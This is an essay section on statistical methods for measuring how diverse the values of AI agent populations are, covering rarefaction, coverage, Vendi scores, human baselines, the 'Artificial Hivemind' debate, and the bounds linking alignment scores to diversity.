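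Diversity of order 0 can barely be estimated, because the population may always hold more positions that are too rare to appear in the sample. Chao and colleagues consider extrapolation at this order reliable only up to about double the sample size.

This complicates the choice of order for splitting diversity. Order 1 is safest when agents have unequal weights, but order 2 needs fewer answers. An operator whose agents have very different numbers of users should probably still use order 1 and collect more answers, because a larger sample reduces the bias but can't fix a split that gives a beta below 1.

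### Equal size or equal coverage

Raw counts of positions are misleading when one sample is larger or more complete than another. *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation* (Chao and Jost, 2012) used counts of beetles from two sites in Costa Rica.

| Site | Beetles | Species | Seen once | Seen twice | Coverage | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-growth forest | 976 | 140 | 70 | 17 | 0.93 | 284 |
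| Old-growth forest | 237 | 112 | 84 | 10 | 0.65 | 463 |

The second-growth site has more species in the data, but the old-growth site appears to have many more in total. Similarly, a researcher who logged 976 answers from one population of agents and 237 from another could wrongly conclude that the first population has more diverse values because more distinct values appeared in its answers.

The traditional remedy is *rarefaction*, which averages the diversity of random subsamples of the larger sample, each the size of the smaller one. This makes the sample sizes equal but still understates differences in diversity. Suppose one population has 10 equally common positions and another has 40. The expected number of positions seen in 20 answers is 8.8 for the first and 15.9 for the second, a ratio of 1.8 instead of 4.

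Chao and Jost propose equalising coverage instead of sample size. Those 20 answers cover 88% of the first population. To cover 88% of the second, we need about 83 answers, which would show 35 positions, four times 8.8. Chao and colleagues extended the method to Hill numbers of every order and proved that expected diversity obeys the replication principle at equal coverage but not at equal sample size.

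Some statisticians object to discarding any data. McMurdie and Holmes (2014), in *Waste not, want not*, called the practice, known as "rarefying", inadmissible. In their abstract, they argue this for detecting which species are more common in one group of samples than in another, a narrower task than measuring diversity.

Willis (2019) argues in *Rarefaction, Alpha Diversity, and Statistics* that two populations with the same number of positions can still differ after rarefaction. Suppose one population has ten equally common positions, while another has one position with 91% of answers and nine with 1% each. Twenty answers from each would show, on average, 8.8 positions in the first and 2.6 in the second. Willis recommends adding an estimate of the unseen categories to each count, then comparing the totals in a model that allows for their uncertainty.

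Schloss (2023), in a reply also titled *Waste not, want not*, points out that McMurdie and Holmes tested a single random subsample, whereas rarefaction averages over many, typically 100 or 1,000. They also dropped the smallest 15% of samples and then counted those samples as errors.

*Rarefaction is currently the best approach to control for uneven sequencing effort* (Schloss, 2024) simulated communities based on 12 sets of microbial data. In one test, all the samples came from the same community, but one group contained the smaller half of the samples and the other the larger half. A sound method should find a false difference about 5% of the time, and only rarefaction did so consistently. Richness estimates that allow for unseen species still rose with sample size, but diversity at order 2 did not.

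Schloss (2026) continued the argument in *Rarefaction is better than robust Aitchison PCA*, which compared rarefaction with a newer method based on the logarithms of abundance ratios and found that the newer method had almost no power to detect small differences between communities.

The two sides are partly addressing different problems. Schloss's simulations show that rarefaction protects against finding false differences when the communities are identical and only the sampling effort differs. Willis wants to know the true number of categories, which no subsample can show. For agents, the dispute matters mainly when the data come from logs of past use. In an experiment, a researcher can keep asking questions until every population reaches the same coverage, so no data have to be discarded.

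### The Vendi Score and sample size

The Vendi Score, which measures diversity from the similarities between answers, also depends on the number of answers. It can never exceed that number, so 50 answers can't score above 50 even if the population has hundreds of distinct views. Friedman and Dieng cite a proof that the error in the entropy used to calculate the score shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* answers, but that rate alone doesn't determine how large the error is at the sample sizes people use.

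In *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, Ospanov and Farnia (2024) measured how Vendi scores change with sample size, using images rather than values. With cosine similarity and embeddings of 768 numbers, the order-1 score had almost stopped rising by 5,000 images. With a *Gaussian* similarity, which falls off smoothly with distance, it was still rising considerably at 20,000. Larger samples were impractical because computing time grows with the cube of the sample size.

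The difference comes from how many independent directions the answers can vary in. With cosine similarity, that number is at most the dimension of the embedding, here 768. A Gaussian similarity has no such limit, so new answers can keep adding small new directions. Ospanov and Farnia propose a version of the score that keeps only the *t* largest eigenvalues and adds the sum of the rest to them in equal parts. They prove that this version converges with a number of samples proportional to *t*.

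They also prove that the order-2 score converges for every similarity function, and in their tests it nearly converged with fewer than 10,000 images. Some bias remains because the score is one over the average squared similarity, and that average includes each answer's similarity to itself. If different answers have an average squared similarity of 0.2, the true score is 5, but 20 answers would give 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 4.2. Leaving out the self-comparisons removes most of the error.

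Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of generated images, because low orders are more sensitive to rare items. But low orders also require the most data. With a few hundred answers from a population of agents, a low-order Vendi Score would mostly reflect the sample size, so it would be fairly comparable only with scores from samples of the same size.

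### Agents that are not independent

Coverage and Chao1 assume that each answer is an independent draw, but a thousand copies of one backbone model don't provide a thousand independent draws from the values that AI systems hold. For the same reason, thirty personas on one model may provide little more information than two independent agents.

Ecologists have a version of these methods for organisms that come in clusters. Chao and colleagues applied it to ants from square-metre plots of forest floor in Costa Rica. They treated each plot as the sampling unit and recorded only which species it contained, because ants from one nest turn up together and counting individuals would exaggerate the evidence.

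The equivalent for agents is to record which positions appear in each model family. Suppose a researcher has a thousand answers from six families. Three positions appear in all six families, two appear in two families each, and three appear in only one family each. That makes 18 + 4 + 3 = 25 appearances, 3 of which are of positions found in only one family, so coverage is about 1 − 3/25 = 0.88. If every position turned up in at least two answers, coverage calculated from individual answers would be 1, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that a seventh family could add nothing.

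Dependence also makes confidence intervals too narrow. Xu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.12 between diversity and alignment across 18 backbone models, with a 95% interval from −0.56 to 0.37. The calculation treats the models as independent, but they come from six families of three. In the worst case, where models from the same family are interchangeable, there are only six independent points, and the same formula gives an interval from −0.85 to 0.77.

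Questions are a sample too. A different fifty dilemmas would give a different beta, however many answers each agent gave to the first fifty.

### Confidence intervals

What to resample depends on what the result is meant to describe. If a hospital uses 12 agents and wants to know how much they differ, those agents are the whole population, and only the questions and answers are samples. If a researcher wants to generalize to AI agents as a whole, the model families are a sample too.

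Questions are easy to resample by *bootstrapping*. The researcher draws as many questions as the study had, allowing repeats, and keeps every agent's answers to each question drawn. Recalculating the average match rates and beta for a thousand such draws shows how much beta depends on the choice of questions.

**Model families** need more care when resampling, because drawing the same family more than once lowers beta. Suppose there are six families, and agents share the same values within a family but not across families, so beta is 6. A random draw of six families with replacement contains only about four different ones, and its beta at order 2 is typically a little over 3. An interval built from such draws could easily exclude the true value of 6.

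It works better to leave out one family at a time. For a large population, beta at order 2 is close to *w* ÷ *b*, the match rate within agents divided by the match rate between agents from different families. Say this ratio is 1.8 for all six families, and 1.9, 1.8, 1.9, 1.3, 1.9 and 1.8 when we leave out each family in turn. With *k* families, the standard error is

√((*k* − 1)/*k* × sum of squared deviations from the average of these values),

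which comes to 0.48. With so few families, a 95% interval extends about 2.6 standard errors on each side, from roughly 0.6 to 3.0. The data are therefore compatible with no difference between families at all. The list of values also shows that most of the apparent diversity comes from the fourth family.

To account for the sampling of both families and questions, the researcher can square the two standard errors, add the squares and take the square root. The result is slightly too large because it counts the randomness of individual answers twice.

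Resampling the recorded answers can never produce a new position, so intervals for the number of positions need an extra step. Before resampling, Chao and colleagues add an estimated number of unseen species (here, positions) to the data. They also warn that two populations can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals partly overlap. None of these intervals accounts for mistakes in coding the answers.

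### Dividing the budget

With a fixed number of answers to pay for, a researcher can ask many agents a few times each or a few agents many times. Take a large population of paired agents, each of which splits its answers evenly between two of the four positions. With 1,000 answers to one dilemma, the standard errors are:

| Design | Pooled share of honesty (true value 0.25) | Same-agent match rate (true value 0.50) |
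|---|---|---|
| 500 agents, 2 answers each | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| 100 agents, 10 answers each | 0.027 | 0.007 |
| 20 agents, 50 answers each | 0.057 | 0.003 |

Sampling more agents improves the estimate of the pooled shares, and collecting more answers per agent improves the estimate of each agent's consistency. Beta depends on both, so the middle design is a reasonable compromise here. If each agent almost always gave the same answer, repeated answers would add little and the first design would be better.

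These figures are valid only if the agents are independent. If all 500 ran on two backbone models, the design would be much weaker than the sample size suggests. A researcher can easily start hundreds of new agents but is limited to existing model families, so it makes sense to include every available family before adding more agents from those already sampled.

The next priority is usually to ask more questions. Suppose 12 agents of this kind give 6,000 answers in total, and the same-agent match rate varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.25. Asking each agent 250 questions twice gives a standard error of about 0.018 for the average match rate. Asking 50 questions ten times gives 0.035, and asking 10 questions fifty times gives 0.079.

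Two answers per question are enough to estimate an average over many questions with the order-2 formulas, but more are needed to describe how one agent behaves in one dilemma or to calculate the order-1 measure without a large correction. A researcher who needs either could ask most questions twice and a random subset 20 or more times. The subset would also show how far the corrected estimates from two answers can be trusted.

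## What a diversity score must be compared with

Anyone who calls a group of AI agents homogeneous has to say what they are comparing it with. Suppose a hospital measures the values of 12 agents, corrects for sampling error and gets a beta of 1.6. That is low compared with the 12 that agents with nothing in common would score, but 12 physicians might also score 1.6 if most of the dilemmas have an answer that most doctors prefer.

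The best-documented dispute about this concerns metaphors and other open-ended writing, not values.

### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued that language models repeat themselves and, more worryingly, one another. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and chose 100 of them. More than 70 models answered each request 50 times, and the main analysis covers 25 of these models. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of the answers. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's own answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

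In their best-known example, 25 models gave 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers formed "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

When Jiang and colleagues paired answers at random across all requests, they found similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, so 0.8 looks extreme by comparison.

Schaeffer and colleagues objected that this reference is too easy to exceed. In their replication, answers to different requests had a median similarity of 0.11. One pair was a blurb for an invented religion and a description of an Earth with twice as much oxygen. Two people answering the same request would also write texts far more alike than that, because both texts would be about the same thing.

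They built a harder reference from pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To find these pairs, they clustered the embeddings for 50 requests and had a language model label the ideas for 15 requests.

| Answers compared | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
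| Same request, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | – | 81% | 61% |

Two quite different metaphors can therefore have a similarity above 0.8. Some of the original effect remains, since answers to the same request pass 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas.

The remaining effect is hard to interpret. The 61% in the last row comes from answers by the same model, so it concerns diversity within models (alpha), not whether models resemble one another. It also appears to count averages, one for each model and request, whereas the rows above it count single pairs. Some excess similarity is also inevitable, because any group of writers sometimes repeats an idea, which makes its pairs more similar on average than pairs selected for having different ideas.

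Jiang and colleagues also used a measure that compares models. For each request, they took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about 8, which they read as strong convergence, because models that didn't overlap at all would give 1. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the opposite extreme, where model names carry no information. Each model would then be missing from the 50 answers with a probability of about 0.125, so we would expect 25 × 0.875 = 21.9 models. They call this figure a heuristic because the 50 most similar answers aren't a random draw, but it is exact if we shuffle the model names, since any 50 answers then carry random names. An average of 8 is far below 21.9, so the models are clearly distinguishable, but comparing it with either extreme doesn't show whether they are more alike than they should be.

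Jiang and colleagues shared data for the reanalysis but do not seem to have published a reply. In their article, they acknowledge that some convergence is statistically expected and that embedding similarity may miss part of the variation in creative writing. Schaeffer and colleagues say the published evidence doesn't establish that the Hivemind is real, but they leave the question open.

### How much the coding matters

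Schaeffer and colleagues tested the two-cluster claim by having a language model record what each answer compares time to. They labelled 750 new answers from 15 models and 2,150 answers from the original study, which came from 43 open-weight models rather than the 25 models in the famous plot. In the original study's answers, 90.2% compared time to a river and 3.3% to weaving. The other metaphors formed a long tail of rare ones, with no second cluster comparable in size to the river.

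The effective number of metaphors depended heavily on how the researchers treated answers that offered a list.

| Data | Answers included | Effective number (order 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 models | all | 6.23 |
| 15 models | only those that commit to one metaphor | 1.86 |
| 43 models | all | 7.11 |
| 43 models | all except those of one model that answers in lists | 2.05 |

That model wrote 50 of the 2,150 answers (2.3%) but supplied 36.8% of the metaphors. Its share was so large because each metaphor in a list counted as much as a whole answer from another model. Fractional coding, which divides each answer's weight among the metaphors it contains, would have reduced its share to 2.3%.

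The same thing can happen with values. An agent that explains what honesty, autonomy and fairness would each imply, without choosing among them, adds three positions to the count every time it answers. A researcher who wants to know what agents prioritize should count such answers as undecided.

The score of 1.86 could also mislead because it is close to what two equally common metaphors would give, whereas the river had 85.1% of these answers and the next metaphor 5.2%. The Hill number of order infinity separates the two cases, since it is 1 ÷ 0.851 = 1.18 here and would be 2 for an even split.

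### Four references for values

The hospital in the opening example could compare its 12 agents with at least four things. The figures below are invented.

| Reference | Its beta | What the agents' beta of 1.6 then shows |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' own answers with shuffled labels | 1.0 | They differ by more than chance |
| One agent run as if it were 12 | 1.1 | They differ by more than the noise in the procedure |
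| 12 randomly chosen physicians | 1.6 | They differ as much as physicians do |
| 12 randomly chosen patients | 2.5 | They differ less than the people they serve |

The hospital could truthfully report that its agents are diverse or that they are homogeneous, depending on the row.

**Shuffled labels.** For each dilemma, the researcher randomly shuffles the answers among the agents, keeping each agent's number of answers the same. After shuffling every dilemma, the researcher recalculates beta, then repeats the whole process perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled betas are at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation for the differences between agents.

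Suppose two agents each answer one dilemma ten times. One favours honesty eight times and the other three times. The uncorrected beta at order 2 is 1.25, and about 7% of shuffles give a beta at least that high, so a gap between 80% and 30% could be due to chance. The shuffle test shows whether agents differ but not by how much, so with thousands of answers it would detect a gap too small to matter to any patient.

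**Identical agents.** The researcher runs one agent 12 times and treats the runs as 12 agents. Some agents are more erratic than others, so it is best to do this for each agent and average the results. Xu and colleagues did this kind of check with five agents that all played Chinese respondents. Repeated runs can also reveal errors that affect a whole run, such as a coder becoming stricter between runs. Shuffling can't separate those errors from real differences between agents.

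Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, used this reference for general writing, not values. They collected at least 30 usable answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 requests. They then placed the distance between models on a scale set by two other distances:

normalised similarity = (random − between models) ÷ (random − within a model),

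where "random" is the average distance between answers drawn from all requests and models. The result is 1 if two models differ no more than two answers from the same model, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs.

With embeddings, the distances were 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs, which gives 0.905. That makes the models look almost interchangeable, even though answers from different models were 74% further apart than answers from the same model. The score is high mainly because random pairs are so far apart, which is the weakness that Schaeffer and colleagues found in the Hivemind study. In their data, different ideas under the same request were about 0.29 apart. Putting 0.29 in place of 0.895 would lower the score to about 0.60. (The two studies used different embedding models, so this is only an illustration.)

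Qiu and colleagues also measured 24 other features of the answers. The models were much less alike in their wording, with a score of 0.341 for overlapping word sequences, and least alike in how they closed an answer, at 0.101. The researchers also compared models released between 2024 and 2026. Among the features that changed significantly, distances within models shrank for 17 of 22, and distances between models grew for 14 of 21. If values followed the same pattern, populations of agents would be moving towards the single-minded type, but this study doesn't test that.

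A diversity score must be compared with the score of a **matched human sample**, in which people answer the same questions in the same format as the agents. There should be as many people as agents, because beta can't exceed the size of the group. Each person has to answer each question at least twice. If people answer only once, the researcher can still compare gamma, using one answer from each agent.

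Testing the claim that AI narrows human expression requires comparing the diversity of models' responses with the diversity of human responses. For example, nearly all the models compare time to a river, but people have done so since antiquity, so the models may be faithfully copying a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues make the same point with the phrase "as busy as a", which most people would presumably complete with "bee".

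A human sample is now hard to collect online. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but did not use the data because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. A researcher measuring values could interview people in person or supervise them while they answer.

Another possible human reference is the text a model learned from. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) quotes a definition of "generative monoculture" as a shift from human-written training data towards less varied output. Comparing the model's output with its training data would show whether training narrowed the range of values, but the researcher would need access to that data and a way to code the values in it.

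A researcher should compare the agents' diversity score with the diversity of values among the people they serve. If the score weights each agent by its number of users, the researcher should sample people in proportion to how much they use the agents. If it weights agents by the decisions they make, the researcher should sample the people those decisions affect, who may never have spoken to an agent.

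A researcher comparing agents with patients has to compare the share of answers that put each value first, as well as the diversity scores. Suppose 60% of patients' answers put autonomy first, 20% honesty, 10% avoiding harm and 10% fairness. The agents' shares for the same values are 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. Both groups have the same Hill number at every order, but their shares overlap by only 40%.

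### What studies with human references have found

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories people had posted on a Reddit forum for writing prompts. Human judges and three automatic methods assessed how similar the narratives were. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. Frontier models in particular converged on a generic narrative that resembled individual human stories, but their stories lacked the variety found across many human authors. Raising the randomness of the models' word choices did not solve the problem.

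*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) compares human texts with versions that language models polished and rewrote. Using the original texts as the reference avoids the problem of finding comparable people. Rewriting kept the core content but reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50%.

These studies concern plots and style, and the evidence on values is thinner and less consistent. On the Reddit dilemmas, models looked far more alike than people did, though noise exaggerated the contrast. Models differed from one another about as much as physicians did on the clinical dilemmas. The results may differ partly because physicians share a training and a professional code, which makes their diversity easier to match than the general public's.

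Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) observe in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that a researcher who uses a human baseline commits to a particular population and notion of human diversity.

### Agreement that comes from the questions

Agents can also agree because a dilemma is one-sided. Suppose two agents each favour honesty in half of all dilemmas and agree 82% of the time. If their choices were independent, we would expect them to agree only half the time. One-sided dilemmas could explain the difference, even though it looks like strong evidence of a shared bias.

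Now suppose each agent favours honesty 90% of the time in the half of the dilemmas where the truth would cause little distress, and 10% of the time in the other half, where it would be devastating. Two independent agents with these rates would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, so the excess agreement disappears.

The choice of baseline can greatly change how correlated models appear. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models on one leaderboard agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. Jo and colleagues later examined 72 models on 14,042 questions and 451 models on a harder set of 11,994, using test questions with correct answers instead of value dilemmas. When they allowed for some questions being harder than others, the excess correlation between models shrank sharply, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

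That doesn't prove the models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate each question's difficulty from the same models' answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they seemed uncorrelated. The correlation among them became visible after the researchers added other developers' models.

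Dilemmas about values have the same problem. If people split evenly on both kinds of dilemma in the example, the 82% agreement would be the homogeneity the researcher is trying to find, and an adjustment based on the agents' own answers would remove it. It would be safer to use people's answers to estimate how one-sided each dilemma is.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough model of "independent" agents can account for any agreement between them. They recommend deciding on theoretical grounds which kinds of agreement count as expected, trying several reasonable choices, and investigating further if the results differ.

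### Whether the instruments measure meaning

All these comparisons depend on how the researcher decides whether two answers are alike. Qiu and colleagues tested embeddings against human judgment by having eight annotators rate 90 pairs of answers, with three ratings for each pair.

| Automatic measure | Correlation with human ratings of meaning |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.417 |
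| Overlap in word sequences | 0.538 |
| Embeddings matched sentence by sentence | 0.606 |

Whole-answer embeddings, the usual choice, did worse than simple word overlap. Their correlation with ratings of form (how an answer is written) was only 0.140, which could be due to chance. Qiu and colleagues edited some pairs to vary the form while keeping the meaning, so the figures might differ for ordinary answers.

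Schaeffer and colleagues found a similarly modest link. Given one pair of answers that share an idea and one pair that don't, embedding similarity is higher for the pair that shares an idea about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In their experiment with prompts, they told 15 models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery and compared the results with those from the plain request. One embedding-based score, the *effective rank*, rose from 43.7 to 120.2 for the pooled answers. This score resembles the order-1 Vendi Score, but the researcher first subtracts the average answer. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. The count of ideas is also imperfect, because the model that labelled the answers could not classify many of the more unusual ones. Still, an operator could nearly triple an embedding-based score like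 the effective rank by rewording the agents' instructions, perhaps without adding any value positions.

Having a language model label the answers removes the need for embeddings but only partly avoids the circularity of models judging models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested their labels on 100 answers from each set of data, and a second language model's main label matched one of the original labels for 100 answers in one set and 96 in the other. Because both labelers were language models, the test could miss errors they share. The labels also recorded what each answer compared time to, which is easier to identify than which value an agent put first.

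In the Hivemind study, Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings, 25 for each answer or pair of answers, and compared them with models' scores. The models' scores followed the average human rating less closely where people disagreed. These ratings were of quality, not similarity, but people also disagree about values, so a model judge that performs well on easy cases may fail on the contested cases that matter for measuring diversity of values.

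Schaeffer and colleagues recommend validating automatic measures against human judgments. The 90 pairs that people rated for Qiu and colleagues are a small step towards this, but the validation would have to match the scale and the kinds of request that researchers now make claims about. For values, a researcher could show people two answers to the same dilemma and ask whether both put the same consideration first. The researcher would then choose the similarity threshold that best separates the pairs rated "same" from those rated "different" and check it on new dilemmas. People won't agree on every pair, and their rate of agreement limits how well we can expect any automatic measure to do.

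### The norm inside the index

Even with a valid measure and a suitable reference, people can still disagree about diversity. Newman and Peres-Neto argue that diversity is an *essentially contested concept*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for a concept that people can reasonably disagree about indefinitely, because using it means both describing something and valuing it. Other examples are fairness in sentencing and democratic representation.

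On this view, every diversity index includes a value judgment, as does the choice of order for Hill numbers. The disagreement affects conservation policy. The global biodiversity framework that governments adopted in 2022 calls for protecting areas of high biodiversity importance but acknowledges that there is "no single definition" of such areas, so each country has to decide for itself which areas qualify.

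The choice of reference also implies a judgment about how diverse the agents should be. Jiang and colleagues write that "we ideally expect" more diversity across models than within one. A population of agents that each hold consistent views but differ from one another would meet that ideal, but a hospital that wants every patient to get the same advice would not want such a population. Using physicians as the reference implies that physicians disagree by about the right amount, although some of their disagreement may come from error or prejudice. Using patients implies that agents should represent the people they serve.

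Newman and Peres-Neto see the lasting disagreement as a reason to be open about these commitments, not as a flaw in the concept. I would add that many narrower questions are uncontested. For example, there is a correct answer to how often a second agent would give a patient a different recommendation, however diversity is defined. People start to disagree about values when someone calls that rate too low. A hospital could therefore publish the rate for its agents next to the rate for its physicians, and say separately which it is aiming for and why.

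## How population diversity relates to each agent's alignment score

Developers usually give each agent an alignment score, but in general these scores don't show how much the agents' values differ. How closely alignment scores and value diversity are linked depends on whether all the agents have the same target or each has its own.

### One target for every agent

Suppose each agent answers a question on a numerical scale, and all of them share a target *t*. If *x* is one agent's answer and *a* is the average of all the agents' answers, then

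x − t = (x − a) + (a − t).

We square both sides and average over the agents. The cross term averages to zero, as it did when we split variance within and between agents. What remains is

average squared misalignment = squared misalignment of the average answer + variance among the agents.

With a target of 4, two very different pairs of agents get the same score.

| Answers | Average squared misalignment | Squared misalignment of the average answer | Variance |
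|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 and 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the variance can't exceed the average squared misalignment. If every agent is perfectly aligned, the variance is zero and all the agents give the same answer. Otherwise, the score sets only an upper limit on diversity.

The equation also works for shares of value positions if we add up the squared errors over the positions. If the target splits evenly over the positions of the four single-minded agents from the start, each agent has a squared error of 0.75 (0.75² for its own position plus 0.25² for each of the other three). The pooled answers match the target exactly, so all of this error is variance among the agents. Retraining each agent to reduce its own error would only remove the differences between them.

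Something similar can happen when the alignment score measures resemblance to the average person. In the study of Reddit dilemmas, Huang, Qin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the average person's choices among Schwartz's values and the average model's. Individual people varied far more than the models did, so the models would probably score higher than most people.

### A separate target for each agent

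Agents that serve different communities may each have their own target. We can then bound how much the diversity of the agents differs from the diversity of their targets. The derivation here uses only the triangle inequality, which states that the distance between two points is never greater than the total distance through a third point.

Let two agents give answers *x* and *y*, with targets *s* and *t*, and write d for distance. Going from one answer to the other by way of both targets is a detour, so

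d(x, y) ≤ d(x, s) + d(s, t) + d(t, y).

Going from one target to the other by way of both answers is also a detour, so

d(s, t) ≤ d(s, x) + d(x, y) + d(y, t).

Together, these mean that the distance between the agents differs from the distance between their targets by at most the sum of the two misalignments. Now average over all pairs. Every agent belongs to the same number of pairs, so the average sum is twice the average misalignment, and

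difference between population diversity and target diversity ≤ 2 × average misalignment.

Diversity here means average pairwise distance, and the same distance has to be used for alignment.

If alignment is 100 minus misalignment, a population with a score of 90 can have a diversity up to 20 points above or below that of the targets. Alignment must be at least 96 to guarantee a difference of no more than 8 points. Two agents with targets of 30 and 70 can reach these limits.

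| Answers | Alignment of each agent | Distance between agents (targets: 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 | 90 | 20 |
| 40 and 80 | 90 | 40 |
| 20 and 80 | 90 | 60 |

Errors towards the middle make the agents more alike, errors in the same direction leave the distance between them unchanged, and outward errors exaggerate it. An alignment score doesn't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure the direction of the errors.

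### Five cultures on one backbone model

In June 2026, Xu and colleagues compared alignment and diversity in agents with separate cultural targets. They used 223 of the 260 questions in the World Values Survey, leaving out those about details of daily life. The main experiments used five agents, representing Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, all running on the same backbone model. The researchers repeated the test with 18 backbone models released between July 2024 and April 2026.

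Each agent's target was the most common answer to each question in its country. The human reference was the average distance between the five countries' most common answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. Since Xu and colleagues used the same distance measure for both scores, we can also use the bound to calculate the highest alignment score possible at each diversity score.

| System | Diversity | Gap from human reference | Highest possible alignment |
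|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 44.07 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (most diverse) | 36.12 | 7.95 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.06 | 19.01 | 90.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (least diverse) | 20.44 | 23.63 | 88.2 |

No system reached the human reference, even though random variation inflated the agents' scores. The best system also scored below the human reference on the spanning-tree measure, at 29.60 compared with 39.37. Newer models were not generally more diverse. The newest model had the highest score in only one of the six model families, Qwen.

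Xu and colleagues conclude that diversity and alignment are largely uncorrelated, based on a correlation of −0.12 across the 18 systems. The data don't support so strong a conclusion, because the 95% interval of −0.56 to 0.37 also includes a moderate negative correlation. The correlation is also harder to interpret because erratic agents tend to end up further from both their targets and the other agents, which lowers it even if the underlying values involve no trade-off.

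Their practical conclusion, that alignment can't stand in for diversity, doesn't depend on the correlation, because agents can score fairly well on alignment without any cultural differences. If all five agents ignored their assigned cultures and gave the average of the five countries' answers, their diversity would be zero. If the countries' answers are about equally far apart, each country's lies 44.07 × √(2/5) ≈ 27.9 from the average, so the agents would still have an alignment of about 72. The score would be slightly lower in practice because agents have to choose whole options.

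A more diverse population can be less well aligned, as two of the systems show. The agents running on Grok 3 were well aligned, but their diversity was only 25.18. Those running on Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most diverse but less well aligned. On individual questions, too, Grok 3's agents tended to be closer to their targets and to one another than Gemini's were.

### Mixing models, cultures and numbers of agents

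Xu and colleagues also let the five agents run on different backbone models. Each agent could use any of 18 models, which gives 18⁵, or about 1.89 million, possible systems. They could score all of them from only 90 sets of answers (18 models times five cultures) because the agents answer independently.

The most diverse mixed system scored 1.65 points higher on diversity than the best single-backbone system. That would put it at about 37.8, more than 6 points below the human reference. The best-aligned mixed system gained 1.51 points of alignment. The two scores can rise together, since one balanced system scored 3.18 points higher on diversity and 1.21 points higher on alignment than a comparable single-backbone system.

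Part of this improvement is guaranteed because the 1.89 million systems include the 18 with a single backbone, so the best of them can't score lower than the best of those 18. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores also favours systems that scored well by luck. An operator who wants to use one of the winning combinations should have its agents take the survey again before relying on the score. Some of the added distance may also come from differences in how models use answer scales, which have nothing to do with Brazilian or Nigerian values.

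The choice of cultures made less difference than one might expect. For three backbone models, Xu and colleagues scored all 11,628 ways of choosing five cultures out of 19. Most systems scored between 20 and 30, and the highest score for each model was between 29.2 and 35.5. These maximums are not comparable with 44.07 because each set of countries has its own human reference. The gap from human societies widened as systems gained agents.

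### A country is not one person

The human reference uses each country's majority answers, so it leaves out disagreement within countries. Xu and colleagues chose it to match their instructions, which asked for typical answers. It can also overstate or understate the differences between countries. If 51% of people in one country and 49% in another answer yes, the majority answers are opposites, although the countries are almost identical. If 95% and 55% answer yes, the majority answers are the same, despite a gap of 40 percentage points.

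Disagreement within countries is large. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday chatbot requests, such as asking for travel tips. Each participant saw 20 of them and chose from four responses to each, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values.

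Most of the requests concerned two contrasts that researchers had previously found in the World Values Survey, one between traditional and secular values and the other between survival (economic and physical security) and self-expression (personal autonomy). People in every country were spread over all four combinations. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores fell in the secular, self-expressive combination, compared with only 41% of people's scores.

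The comparison overstates the contrast somewhat. Each participant saw only about 14 requests on these two contrasts, so chance widened the spread of people's scores, while each model's score covered all the requests. Choosing a response is also a different task from writing one. Still, the survey shows the weakness of using majority answers as the reference. A system of five agents could reproduce all five countries' majority answers and get the full human score of 44.07, yet have no agent that represents the many people who disagree with most others in their country.

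*Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) compares models with individual people. Language models were given details such as age, region, education and social class for 80 survey respondents from each of 14 countries, and answered 31 questions as each person. The real answers of people from different countries were 37.9 points apart on average. When six small open models answered for them, the average gap was between 17.5 and 31.2 points, depending on the model.

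The 37.9 can't be compared with the earlier 44.07 because the two studies calculate distance differently. But the models scored below both human references, so the conclusion that they are less diverse than people doesn't depend on using majority answers, though the size of the gap does. Individual respondents are also an imperfect reference, because careless answers raise the human score just as erratic agents raise the models' score.

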